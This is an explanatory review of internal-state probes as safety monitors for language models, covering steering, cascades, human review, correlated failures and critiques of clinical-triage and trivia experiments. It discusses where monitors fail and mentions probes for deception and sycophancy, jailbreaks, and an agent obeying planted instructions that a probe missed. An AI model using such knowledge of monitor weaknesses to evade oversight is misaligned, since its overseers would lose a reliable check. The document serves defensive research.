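# Internal-State Probes as Independent Safety Monitors for Language Models

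## Internal probes and the choice between flagging and repairing an answer

A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate whether some property, such as danger to a patient, is present in the text. Developers can use that estimate to repair the answer, correcting it if it is wrong, or to flag it, leaving it unchanged and sending the case to a further check. Google and Anthropic already run probes on their public models, mainly to screen for misuse, while much research has gone into repair. Which use removes more errors depends partly on the probe and partly on whatever receives its signal.

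### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every token position a layer does two things: an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network transforms the result. The layer adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling,

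h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + network output.

The vector h at a given layer and token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers, so a 40-token message produces 1,120 activations, or about four million numbers. The running sum matters for repair because anything added to an activation at one layer carries forward to every later layer, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains.

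### How a probe works

Alain and Bengio introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) as a way to study what the middle layers of a neural network contain. Safety researchers have since turned it into a detector, and the recipe is short. Suppose physicians have labelled several hundred patient messages as hazardous or harmless. A researcher runs each message through the model, saves the activations at one layer and averages them over the tokens, so that each message becomes a single vector h. The probe then computes

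score = w·h + b,

where w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and b is a constant. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1; a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. Training adjusts w and b until the hazards come out near 1 and the harmless messages near 0. The language model itself does not change. In use, the operator picks a threshold and acts on anything above it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe this arrangement for probes that screen prompts to Google's model for help with cyberattacks.

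Probes add little computation because they read activations the model already computes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. This difference makes it practical for an operator to run a probe on all traffic.

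The weak point is the training data, since a probe will use whatever separates the two groups of examples. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained a deception probe on pairs of transcripts in which the opening instruction called the assistant either honest or deceptive. They had to hide that instruction from the probe, because otherwise it could have learned to spot the word. A triage probe could similarly learn to detect mentions of chest pain instead of hazardous messages.

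### How steering works

Steering changes the activations while the model runs:

h ← h + αv.

Here v is a vector that points from one kind of activation towards another, and α sets the size of the push. An early method, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), computed v from the difference between the activations of two opposed prompts, such as "love" and "hate". It is now more common to use the difference between two averages, such as the mean activation for hazardous messages minus the mean for harmless ones. Bajwa and Poesio scaled their vectors so that α = 1 moved the mean activation of examples without the behaviour exactly onto the mean of examples with it. The remaining layers process the altered activation as usual, so the same v can have different effects in different contexts, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes.

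A good probe direction often makes a poor steering vector, even though w and v are in the same space. A direction can separate two groups of messages very well even if later layers don't use it to choose words. In one 8-billion-parameter model, Bajwa and Poesio found that for deception and for high-stakes situations, logistic regression (the training method described above) gave the better detector and the difference of averages gave the better steering vector. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, the pattern reversed.

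### One message, four designs

Suppose a patient writes to a clinic: "I've been taking ibuprofen every few hours for my back. Since yesterday my stools are black and I'm dizzy when I stand up. Would a heating pad be better?" Black stools and dizziness in someone taking ibuprofen can mean internal bleeding. The model drafts a friendly reply about heating pads. The probe's score is 0.91, well above the clinic's threshold.

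In a repair design, the software adds αv to the activations and has the model write the reply again. If this works, the patient reads within seconds that they need urgent care, without taking up anyone else's time. If it fails, the patient gets another bad answer and nobody finds out. A false alarm can also do harm, because the software steers a reply that was fine. Another way to change an answer is to add written guidance to the model's context. *The cognitive companion* (2026) describes a monitoring design with a mode that does this for AI agents whose reasoning has gone off track.

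The clinic could instead block the draft and send a fixed notice telling the patient to phone. This doesn't rely on the model to write a better reply, but every false alarm deprives a patient of a useful answer. When Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced probes for cyber misuse at Anthropic, they raised the possibility of blocking traffic in real time and warned that this would create friction for legitimate security research. A less restrictive option is to pass the request to another model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a safeguard meant to prevent help with building rival AI systems. The safeguard at first modified the model's capabilities while it ran, but the company replaced it with one that passes such requests to a less capable model. Both versions were meant to withhold help, so we can learn little from them about whether repair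 works.

Escalation, which engineers call a cascade, sends the message and the draft to a second classifier that takes more computing to run and decides what happens next. Since a flag at the first stage leads only to some extra computing, Cunningham and colleagues could let their first-stage classifier flag far more traffic than they would want to refuse. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system passes anything below the lower one, acts at once on anything above the upper one, and sends the cases in between to a language model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found evidence that a probe needs a second stage. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. They judged that too weak for a monitor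 whose false alarms affect users directly, but saw a use for probes as a first filter at looser thresholds. A cascade can still miss a case if the first stage doesn't flag it. If the probe had scored the bleeding patient at 0.2, for example, the second classifier would never have received the message.

Finally, the flag can go to a person. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) proposed this use in *Interpretability without actionability* after a clinical triage experiment. In triage, a nurse would read the message and the draft, then decide. The nurse can phone the patient or look up the medical record, which no classifier in the chain can do. But nurses are slow and expensive, and they may stop taking the flags seriously if most are false alarms.

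Only escalation and human review are flags in the strict sense. They depend on the next check being right and arriving in time, whereas a repair depends on the steered model writing a correct answer.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Basu and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B 200 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and compared its answers with physicians' labels. They used a keyword search to determine whether each answer treated the message as a hazard. These are the results for the model's answers without a probe.

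| | Physicians: hazard | Physicians: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer: hazard | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| Model's answer: harmless | 9 | 170 | 179 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of real hazards that a detector catches, here 3 of 12, or 25%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone, 170 of 188, or 90%. The base rate, the share of all cases that are real hazards, is 12 of 200, or 6%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real hazards, 3 of 21, or 14%. The sensitivity is very uncertain because there were only 12 hazards (the 95% interval runs from 7% to 59%). Plain accuracy would be misleading because the model was right on 173 messages, while a system that never raised an alarm would have been right on 188.

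Positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. The same model also answered 200 messages that a physician had written for the study, 66% of which were hazards. Its specificity was much worse on that set, at 68%, but 74% of its alarms were correct because hazards were so common. In routine care, with a base rate of 6%, even a far better detector, with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, would raise 94 false alarms and 54 true ones in every 1,000 messages.

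AUROC can't be calculated from the table because it requires graded scores, and the answers are only yes or no. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless message. With 12 hazards and 188 harmless messages, this is the share of the 2,256 possible pairs in which the hazard scores higher, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering.

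AUROC is the most common figure in research on probes, but it doesn't measure how a probe performs at any particular threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe on an AI agent that had just read a web page or file with malicious instructions planted in it. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent went on to obey the instructions. This can happen when a few harmless cases score higher than all the dangerous ones.

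Setting a reliable threshold is also difficult. By Gao's calculation, an operator who wants 95% confidence that the false alarm rate will stay below 5% needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set one. False alarms also become more likely over a long exchange. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% at each of ten independent points, the chance of at least one is 40%. A threshold may also fail on new data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that on a new set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A clinic would therefore have to set its threshold using its own messages.

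### What "independent" can mean

Basu and colleagues called their proposed probe an "independent safety monitor". "Independent" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A monitor can be independent in the sense that it does not alter the answer, and probes are designed this way. A probe computes a score from the model's activations and writes nothing back, so the draft about heating pads has the same wording it would have had without the probe. Whoever acts on the flag makes any later changes.

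Independence may also mean that the probe and the other check make different errors. There is reason to doubt that they do. The model computes its activations from the text by a fixed rule, so, as Gao shows, they hold no information about the outcome that the full text lacks. An ideal reader of the text could therefore match any probe. Real readers are not ideal, though, and some results are encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores on attempted jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards) correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. McKenzie and colleagues got better results by averaging a probe's scores with a text monitor's, even when the monitor was weaker than the probe. *Activation Monitoring*, a conference abstract, reports that the errors of probes and text classifiers are uncorrelated.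 But a lower correlation between scores still leaves room for shared misses, and none of these studies compared a probe with a nurse. The probe also reads the same activations that the model uses to produce its answer. If nothing in those activations separates black stools from an ordinary upset stomach, the probe and the answer will both fail. How much harm these shared misses do depends on the rule for combining the two checks.

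An opinion is usually called independent if a person forms it before hearing anyone else's. In the triage study, three physicians labelled each case separately before settling their disagreements. A second classifier can also work independently by scoring the text without receiving the probe's score, even if the system later combines the two scores, as Cunningham and colleagues' does. A nurse who receives only flagged messages cannot, because she or he knows that the probe flagged every one. The clinic could mix in unflagged messages or have the nurse judge each message before seeing whether it was flagged, but either would take more of the nurse's time. A probe leaves the answer unchanged by design, but claims that its errors are separate, or that the two verdicts are reached independently, need evidence from the particular system.

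Medicine is a useful comparison because hospitals have been adding second signals to a first judgement for decades and have measured how this changes what the whole system catches and misses. Probe research has mostly measured the detector alone, so it offers much less evidence about how people act on a flag. Breast screening uses two of the main arrangements. In double reading, two readers judge the same mammogram (a breast X-ray), and a rule settles their disagreements, often through discussion or a third reader. In computer-aided detection (CAD), software marks suspicious places on the image, and the reader still makes the decision.

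## Theory of when a second signal reduces error

Double reading, CAD and running a probe beside a clinic's model all require a rule for combining two judgements into one decision. The benefit of the second signal depends on that rule and on how often both checks miss the same hazards. If a person acts on the signal, the benefit also depends on how the signal changes that person's judgement.

### Rules for combining two checks

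The clinic could flag a message if either the model or the probe classifies it as a hazard. A hazard then gets through only if both checks miss it, so the pair catches at least as many hazards as the better check alone. Specificity falls, because a harmless message now has two chances to set off an alarm. This rule suits settings where a miss is far worse than a false alarm. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes plant safety systems in which two separate channels monitor the plant and either one alone can shut it down.

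The clinic could instead flag a message only if both checks fire. False alarms become rare, but a hazard goes unflagged if either check misses it. Few clinics would choose this rule outright, but a cascade amounts to the same rule because both stages must fire before the system acts.

Under arbitration, the clinic accepts the verdict when the checks agree and sends disagreements to a third judge, such as a nurse. The nurse reviews only the doubtful cases, but never sees a hazard that both checks missed. Some systems have no third judge and treat disagreement as a reason for caution. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions railway signalling around Gothenburg in which the lights turned red whenever two separately written programs gave different results. The clinic's equivalent would be to show the fixed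 notice telling the patient to phone.

### The joint miss rate

Pick a hazard at random. Let A be 1 if the model misses it and 0 if the model catches it, and define B in the same way for the probe. The averages of A and B over all hazards are the two miss rates, p and q. The product AB is 1 only when both checks miss, so the average of AB is the joint miss rate. The covariance of A and B is the average of (A − p)(B − q). Multiplying out the brackets shows that this equals the average of AB minus pq, and so

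P(both miss) = pq + cov(A, B).

If two checks each miss 10% of hazards and their misses are unrelated, the covariance is zero and they jointly miss 1%. If they miss exactly the same hazards, the covariance is 0.09, the joint miss rate is 10%, and the second check catches nothing new. If they never miss the same hazard, the covariance is −0.01, and flagging a hazard when either check fires catches everything. The joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, which limits the effect of overlap when one check is very good.

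The same formula works for false alarms, with harmless messages in place of hazards. Under the either-fires rule, overlapping false alarms are better than separate ones, since the nurse reviews one message instead of two. When both checks have to fire, overlapping misses also do less harm, because the share of hazards that both catch is (1 − p)(1 − q) + cov(A, B), which rises with the covariance. A clinic using the either-fires rule should therefore look for a probe that misses different hazards from the model. In a cascade, the hazards lost at the first stage should ideally be ones the second stage would have missed anyway.

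### Why separately built checks fail together

It is tempting to think that checks built by people who never spoke to each other will make unrelated errors. Software engineers had this hope for N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why it asks too much. For each possible input x, let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs drawn at random from this population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that turn up in use gives

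P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. This means programs fail together more often than chance would suggest, even when their authors had no contact. If one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

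Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails on 26% of tosses instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. The gap is small because the conditions are so similar. Littlewood and colleagues give a more extreme hypothetical example, in which 99% of inputs cause no failures and a few rare ones cause up to 70% of programs to fail. A single program fails 0.58% of the time and a pair fails together 0.37% of the time, compared with 0.003% if their failures were independent. Adding the second program therefore removes only about a third of the failures. Patient messages may well be closer to this example than to the coins, since some hazards are obvious and others are hidden in a vague complaint.

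Eckhardt and Lee show that when more than half of the population of versions gets an input wrong, adding versions to a majority vote makes a wrong result more likely on that input.

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by experiment. They gave 27 students at universities in Virginia and California the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a program for a small part of an anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar points, check fifteen conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million more random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million tests.

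Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused more than one program to fail, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs (a figure that follows from the study's test statistic). Two inputs caused eight programs to fail at once. Programs from different universities also failed together, including one from Virginia and one from California that did so 325 times.

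Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically valid but can fail when numerical precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. The students gave similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task had been hardest, as one would expect if difficulty lies in the input.

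Extra versions can still improve reliability. Littlewood and colleagues report that trios of the 27 programs, deciding by vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, although some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the task they had used, for which the longest program had 1,004 lines. Supporters of N-version programming still attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. Whether extra versions help has become a practical question again because language models make them cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

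Keeping the authors apart is not the only way to get different errors. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams build by deliberately different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ for one and φ for the other, and

P(both fail) = (average of θ)(average of φ) + cov(θ, φ).

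Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs on which one method tends to fail are easy for the other, the two fail together less often than independence would predict. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming this in advance for a real system. They do expect two versions built with different methods to share fewer failures than two built with the same method, if the versions are equally reliable.

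By this reasoning, a second text classifier trained on the same labelled messages is a poor complement to the first, and a probe may be a better one. Cunningham and colleagues measured a lower correlation between a probe and a text classifier, which is consistent with this. But a probe that tends to fail on different messages from the first classifier can still be a worse complement than a second text classifier if it fails on too many messages overall. Some cases may also be hard for any method. Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch mammography study in which radiologists made more mistakes on the examinations that the AI was uncertain about.

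### A worked example

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages, 60 of which are hazards. The model's own answers catch 45% of the hazards and leave 84% of the harmless messages alone, so the model misses 33 hazards and raises 150 false alarms. The clinic then adds a probe with an assumed sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%, which by itself would miss 6 hazards and raise 47 false alarms.

If the model and the probe miss hazards independently, the joint miss rate is 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.055, or 3.3 of the 60 hazards. A harmless message triggers neither alarm with probability 0.84 × 0.95 = 0.798, so the either-fires rule raises 190 false alarms among the 940 harmless messages. If the probe instead misses only hazards that the model also misses, all 6 of the probe's misses are joint misses, and the covariance between misses is 0.045, the highest value these two miss rates allow.

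The table gives the results for each rule. The arbitration results assume a nurse who judges nine in ten of the disputed messages correctly, and all the results assume that false alarms are independent.

| Arrangement | Missed hazards, independent misses | Missed hazards, complete overlap | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 33 | 33 | 150 |
| Probe alone | 6 | 6 | 47 |
| Flag if either fires | 3.3 | 6 | 190 |
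| Flag only if both fire | 35.7 | 33 | 8 |
| Nurse settles disagreements | 6.5 | 8.7 | 26 |

The either-fires rule looks excellent in both columns compared with the model alone. The probe is so much better than the model that complete overlap adds fewer than three missed hazards. The rule looks worse compared with the probe alone. With complete overlap, keeping the model's alarms adds 143 false alarms and catches no more hazards. With independent misses, it catches 2.7 more hazards, with 53 false alarms for each. A clinic that had such a probe should ask whether the model's alarms are still worth acting on.

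Arbitration removes almost half of the probe's false alarms, but it misses slightly more hazards than the probe alone, because the nurse sometimes overrules a correct alarm. The nurse would have to read a little over 200 of the 1,000 messages.

A correlation coefficient can hide the overlap between the model's misses and the probe's. With complete overlap, where the model misses every hazard that the probe misses, the correlation is only 0.30, because the model misses so many more hazards than the probe. Anyone who saw that number without the miss rates might think the checks were nearly independent. Overlap is also hard to measure, because the only evidence comes from the hazards that the probe missed, and there are only six here. If the model had missed five of those six, the overlap would look strong, but independent checks would produce five or more shared misses about one time in six.

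### When hazards are rare

If the base rate falls to 1 in 10,000 and the two detectors stay the same, a million messages contain 100 hazards. The either-fires rule catches about 95 of them if misses are independent and 90 if they overlap completely, and it raises about 202,000 false alarms in both cases. With independent misses, only about one flag in 2,100 is real, compared with 23% of flags at a base rate of 6%. Reading the flags at a minute each would take roughly 3,400 hours.

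For the person reading these flags, the false alarm rate matters far more than overlap, which only changes the figure to one in 2,200. If the clinic used the probe alone, about one flag in 560 would be real. If both checks had to fire, one in 200 would be real, but the pair would miss about 60 of the 100 hazards. For half of the probe's flags to be real, it could flag only about one harmless message in 11,000, and it currently flags one in 20. At base rates like this, a probe needs a far stricter threshold, or a second stage with very few false alarms, before its flags reach a person.

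### How an alarm changes the person who receives it

The calculations so far assume that each check has a fixed miss rate, but people judge a case differently when they know whether an alarm has sounded. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied this arrangement on flight decks and in power-plant control rooms, where an automated monitor raises alarms by preset rules and a human operator also watches. They used signal detection theory, which distinguishes between an observer's ability to tell hazards from harmless cases and the observer's threshold, meaning how much evidence they want before acting. An operator has reason to lower this threshold after an alarm and raise it when there is none.

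The clinic's numbers show how large the shift should be. Overall, harmless messages outnumber hazards by about 16 to 1. Among the messages that the probe flags, the odds are roughly even, with 54 hazards and 47 harmless messages. Among the rest, 893 are harmless and 6 are hazards, or about 150 to 1. Suppose the clinic considers one missed hazard as bad as 16 false alarms. Without the probe, a nurse should act whenever a message looks more typical of hazards than of harmless messages. After a flag, the nurse should act unless the message looks at least 18 times as typical of harmless messages as of hazards. If the probe doesn't flag the message, the nurse should act only if it looks at least nine times as typical of hazards as of harmless messages.

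This arithmetic assumes that the nurse and the probe respond to different clues. If both respond to the words "black stools", the flag adds little new information, and such a large shift would count the same evidence twice. However, according to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggested that people adjust their thresholds too little.

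Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes compliance, which means acting because there is an alarm, from reliance, which means holding back because there is none. Compliance makes sense if most alarms are real, and reliance makes sense if the detector misses few hazards. Loosening a probe's threshold so that it flags more cases therefore strengthens the case for reliance and weakens the case for compliance. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) links undue compliance to acting on false alarms and undue reliance to overlooking hazards for which no alarm sounded.

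In this way, a good detector can leave the pair no better than the person alone. Suppose a nurse who reads all 1,000 messages without help catches 48 of the 60 hazards, and the probe flags 54 of the 60. The nurse now reads only the flagged messages, so the 6 hazards that the probe missed go unnoticed. Because nearly half of the flags are false, the nurse has also become sceptical and dismisses 6 of the real ones. The pair catches 48 hazards, as many as the nurse did alone and fewer than the probe flagged. The nurse does read about 100 messages instead of 1,000, which may be worth a lot to a busy clinic.

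### CAD as a human-machine pair

In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) analysed this problem for computer-aided detection in breast screening. They began with the procedure its designers intended, in which the reader and the software search the mammogram separately and the reader then examines every suspicious place that either has found. Here the either-fires rule covers only the search, so the software can't help if the reader looks at a cancer and takes it for something harmless. Strigini and colleagues also doubted that readers keep searching and judging separate, or that they judge in the same way when the software is present.

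They therefore moved to a model with fewer assumptions. It needs only the reader's miss rate for cancers that the software has marked and the miss rate for cancers that it has left unmarked. Let t be the second rate minus the first. Then, for cancers of a given kind,

P(reader misses) = P(reader misses a marked cancer) + P(software fails to mark it) × t.

If t is zero, better software does not change the reader's miss rate. Even if t is large, better software cannot bring that rate below the reader's miss rate for marked cancers. Reducing it further requires changing how the reader judges what the software has marked.

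Strigini and colleagues illustrated the formula with invented figures of a realistic size.

| | Share of cancers | Software fails to mark | Reader misses if marked | Reader misses if unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cancers | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult cancers | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

With these figures the reader misses 18.9% of all cancers. If engineers cut the software's failures on easy cancers to a tenth, the reader still misses 18.7%, because t is only 0.04 for those cancers. The same improvement on difficult cancers, where t is 0.5, lowers the miss rate to 17.1%, and perfect software would lower it to 16.6%. In a trial where 20% of the cancers were difficult, the same reader with the original software would miss 23.5%, so a trial result doesn't carry over directly to a clinic with a different mix of cases. The same caution applies to results for a probe tested on a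 set with unusually many hazards.

In the triage clinic, a probe's average sensitivity is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. Flagging the message about black stools adds little if nearly every nurse would see the danger anyway. The probe is more useful for hazards that nurses tend to miss but recognise when alerted to them.

However, a high t doesn't prove that the marks influenced the reader. Suppose a group of cancers contains some obvious ones, which the reader and the software both find, and some faint ones, which both miss. The reader will do much better on marked cancers than on unmarked ones, even without looking at the marks. Researchers would have to split the group more finely to find out whether the marks had any influence, and they may not have enough cases.

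The reader's two miss rates may also change when the software does. Alberdi and colleagues described several ways a more sensitive tool could lead a person to miss more. Higher sensitivity usually brings more false marks, which take time and attention to check, so the reader may cut short the search of the rest of the image. A reader who would once have recalled a patient over a borderline spot may also start waiting to see whether the software marks it. False marks can cause misses even when the reader distrusts the tool, and even on images where the tool is right. Training readers to rely on the software less would therefore address only some of the causes.

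## Experiments that used the same internal signal to detect errors and to correct them

Three studies from 2026 allow a fairly direct comparison between detecting errors and correcting them. Each trained a probe on a model's activations, then tried to correct the same model's errors by changing those activations. All three found errors easier to detect than to correct, but how much easier depends heavily on how they counted errors. None of the studies showed the probe's flags to a person.

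### Four attempts to repair triage answers

Basu and colleagues tested language models on 400 patient messages, 200 of them real and 200 written by a physician. The messages contained 144 hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 and missed 79, while Guide Labs' Steerling-8B detected 51. Steerling passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, and a user can overwrite the strength of each one.

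The first repair method overwrote the 20 concepts most closely tied to each type of hazard, using only the physician-written messages. Basu and colleagues applied the other three methods to Qwen. In one, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into thousands of separate features, and set the 20 features most strongly linked to hazards to the levels they had when the model caught a hazard. The remaining two, activation patching and the "truthfulness separator vector", were nearly the same intervention one layer apart. Both added a vector pointing from the average activation for missed hazards to the average for caught ones.

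| Method and strength | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards spoiled | Random control (corrected, spoiled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts set to zero (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 of 85, 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 79, 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | none reported |
| Activation patching, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none reported |
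| Separator vector, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 of 79, 7 of 65 |
| Separator vector, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | none |

The concept method did more harm than good, and overwriting random concepts did about as well. It corrected more misses when it switched hazard concepts off than when it switched them on, which suggests that the corrections came from disturbing the model in general. The autoencoder method changed no answers. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the change, but they report no test showing that the same code could alter any answer, so a technical fault is also possible.

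Strong steering with the separator vector gave the best result, raising the number of hazards that would have been caught from 65 to 80 of 144, a net gain of 15. There was not enough computing budget to run the random control at this strength. At α = 5, the separator vector had a net gain of 10, while a random vector corrected 3 missed hazards but made the model miss 9 it had caught before, so the separator vector's direction probably mattered.

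There are still reasons to doubt the 19 corrections. Basu and colleagues computed the vector from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, which tends to inflate the result. They also report corrections and spoiled answers only for hazards. A vector that made the model more likely to flag any message would also correct missed hazards, but it would raise false alarms among the 256 harmless messages. Without a count of those false alarms, readers can't tell whether steering improved the model's triage or only made it warn more often.

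The scoring is also a problem. The keyword search looked for phrases such as "call your doctor". But the prompt told the model that a care coordinator had passed on the message, so the model often advised the coordinator to contact the patient's healthcare provider, and the search missed those answers. When Basu and colleagues refined the search, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45% to 73% (105 of 144 hazards), so about half of the 79 "missed" hazards seem to have received reasonable advice. Basu and colleagues argue that the original search did not bias the comparison because it treated steered and unsteered answers alike. However, if steering changed "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor", the search would record a correction even though the advice was the same. Rescoring the steered answers with the refined search would show how many of the 19 corrections were real.

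### What the triage probe detected

The probe did best at layer 23, with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract the model's sensitivity of 45% from this to get a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model encodes and what it outputs. The subtraction mixes two measures, since sensitivity, unlike AUROC, depends on how often a detector raises an alarm.

Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified 96.25% of the 400 messages correctly, so it made 15 mistakes. Qwen's answers, scored by the original keyword search, contained 119 mistakes (79 misses and 40 false alarms). Even if all 15 of the probe's mistakes were misses, it caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90%, well above the model's 73% under the refined search. So the gap on these messages was real, but probably much smaller than 53 points.

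It is harder to say whether the probe detected danger, because the hazards and the harmless cases came mostly from different sources. The physician-written set supplied 132 of the 144 hazards, and the real messages supplied 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A detector that used only the source of a message, and flagged everything the physician wrote, would catch 92% of the hazards and leave 73% of the harmless messages unflagged, for an AUROC of about 0.83. A probe could pick up the source from writing style, since a physician composing a test case probably doesn't write like a patient or a clinic.

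The source of the messages can't explain all of the probe's accuracy, though. The set contains 36,864 pairs of one hazard and one harmless message, and an AUROC of 0.982 means the probe ranked about 680 of them in the wrong order. Even if all 680 were pairs of physician-written messages, the AUROC within that set would be about 0.92, so the probe must have separated hazards from harmless cases among those messages. The same calculation gives a minimum AUROC of only about 0.70 for the real messages, because they form far fewer pairs. Basu and colleagues do not report the AUROC for each source, and the real messages are the ones that resemble a clinic's daily work.

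The probe also did nearly as well at layer 0, the earliest that Basu and colleagues recorded, with an AUROC of 0.964. Activations there have had little processing, and the probe used their average over the whole message, so its input was close to a list of the words. Words such as "overdose" or "chest pain" may have been enough for the probe to succeed, which makes it doubtful that the model had worked out the danger and then failed to act on it. The study doesn't include the obvious comparison, an ordinary text classifier trained on the same labels.

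A monitor could also find some gaps between knowledge and action from text alone, without a probe. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) examined cancer-treatment decisions by much newer models. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. This measure differs from Basu and colleagues'.

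### The monitor that nobody tried

Basu and colleagues suggested that future work could use the probe as an independent monitor. They did not set a threshold for the flag, combine it with the model's answers or ask a clinician to review any flagged case.

The reported figures allow a rough comparison between detection and steering. The probe made only 15 mistakes in total, so it must have recognised at least 64 of the 79 hazards that the model missed under the original scoring, with at most 15 false alarms. The best steering result corrected 19. A reviewer who acted correctly on every flag would therefore have prevented at least three times as many misses on this dataset as steering did.

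The estimate is much weaker for real messages. The model missed nine of the 12 real hazards, and the probe could have missed those nine too and still reached 96% accuracy. A convincing trial would need many more real hazards and a probe trained without messages from the clinic where it is tested. It would also need to measure what the reviewer did with the flags.

### Trivia questions that the model may be unable to answer

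Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short factual answers. The researchers trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the answer was wrong. To steer the model, they took the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers and added it just before the model began to answer. They tried three strengths in each direction.

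Steering corrected no answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and steering strength. Steering at the final layer instead, or sampling words with some randomness, made no difference. Roy and colleagues concluded that a direction that detects errors does not necessarily control them, but noted that they had steered at only one token position and one layer at a time.

This was probably not a fair test of repair. The models answered between 9.6% and 64.1% of the questions correctly, and many of the wrong answers probably concerned facts that the model had never stored. The steering vector is the same for every question, so it might make a model more cautious, but it can't supply a missing fact, such as who wrote a particular novel. Refusing to answer would have been an improvement in such cases, but Roy and colleagues counted only correct answers as successes.

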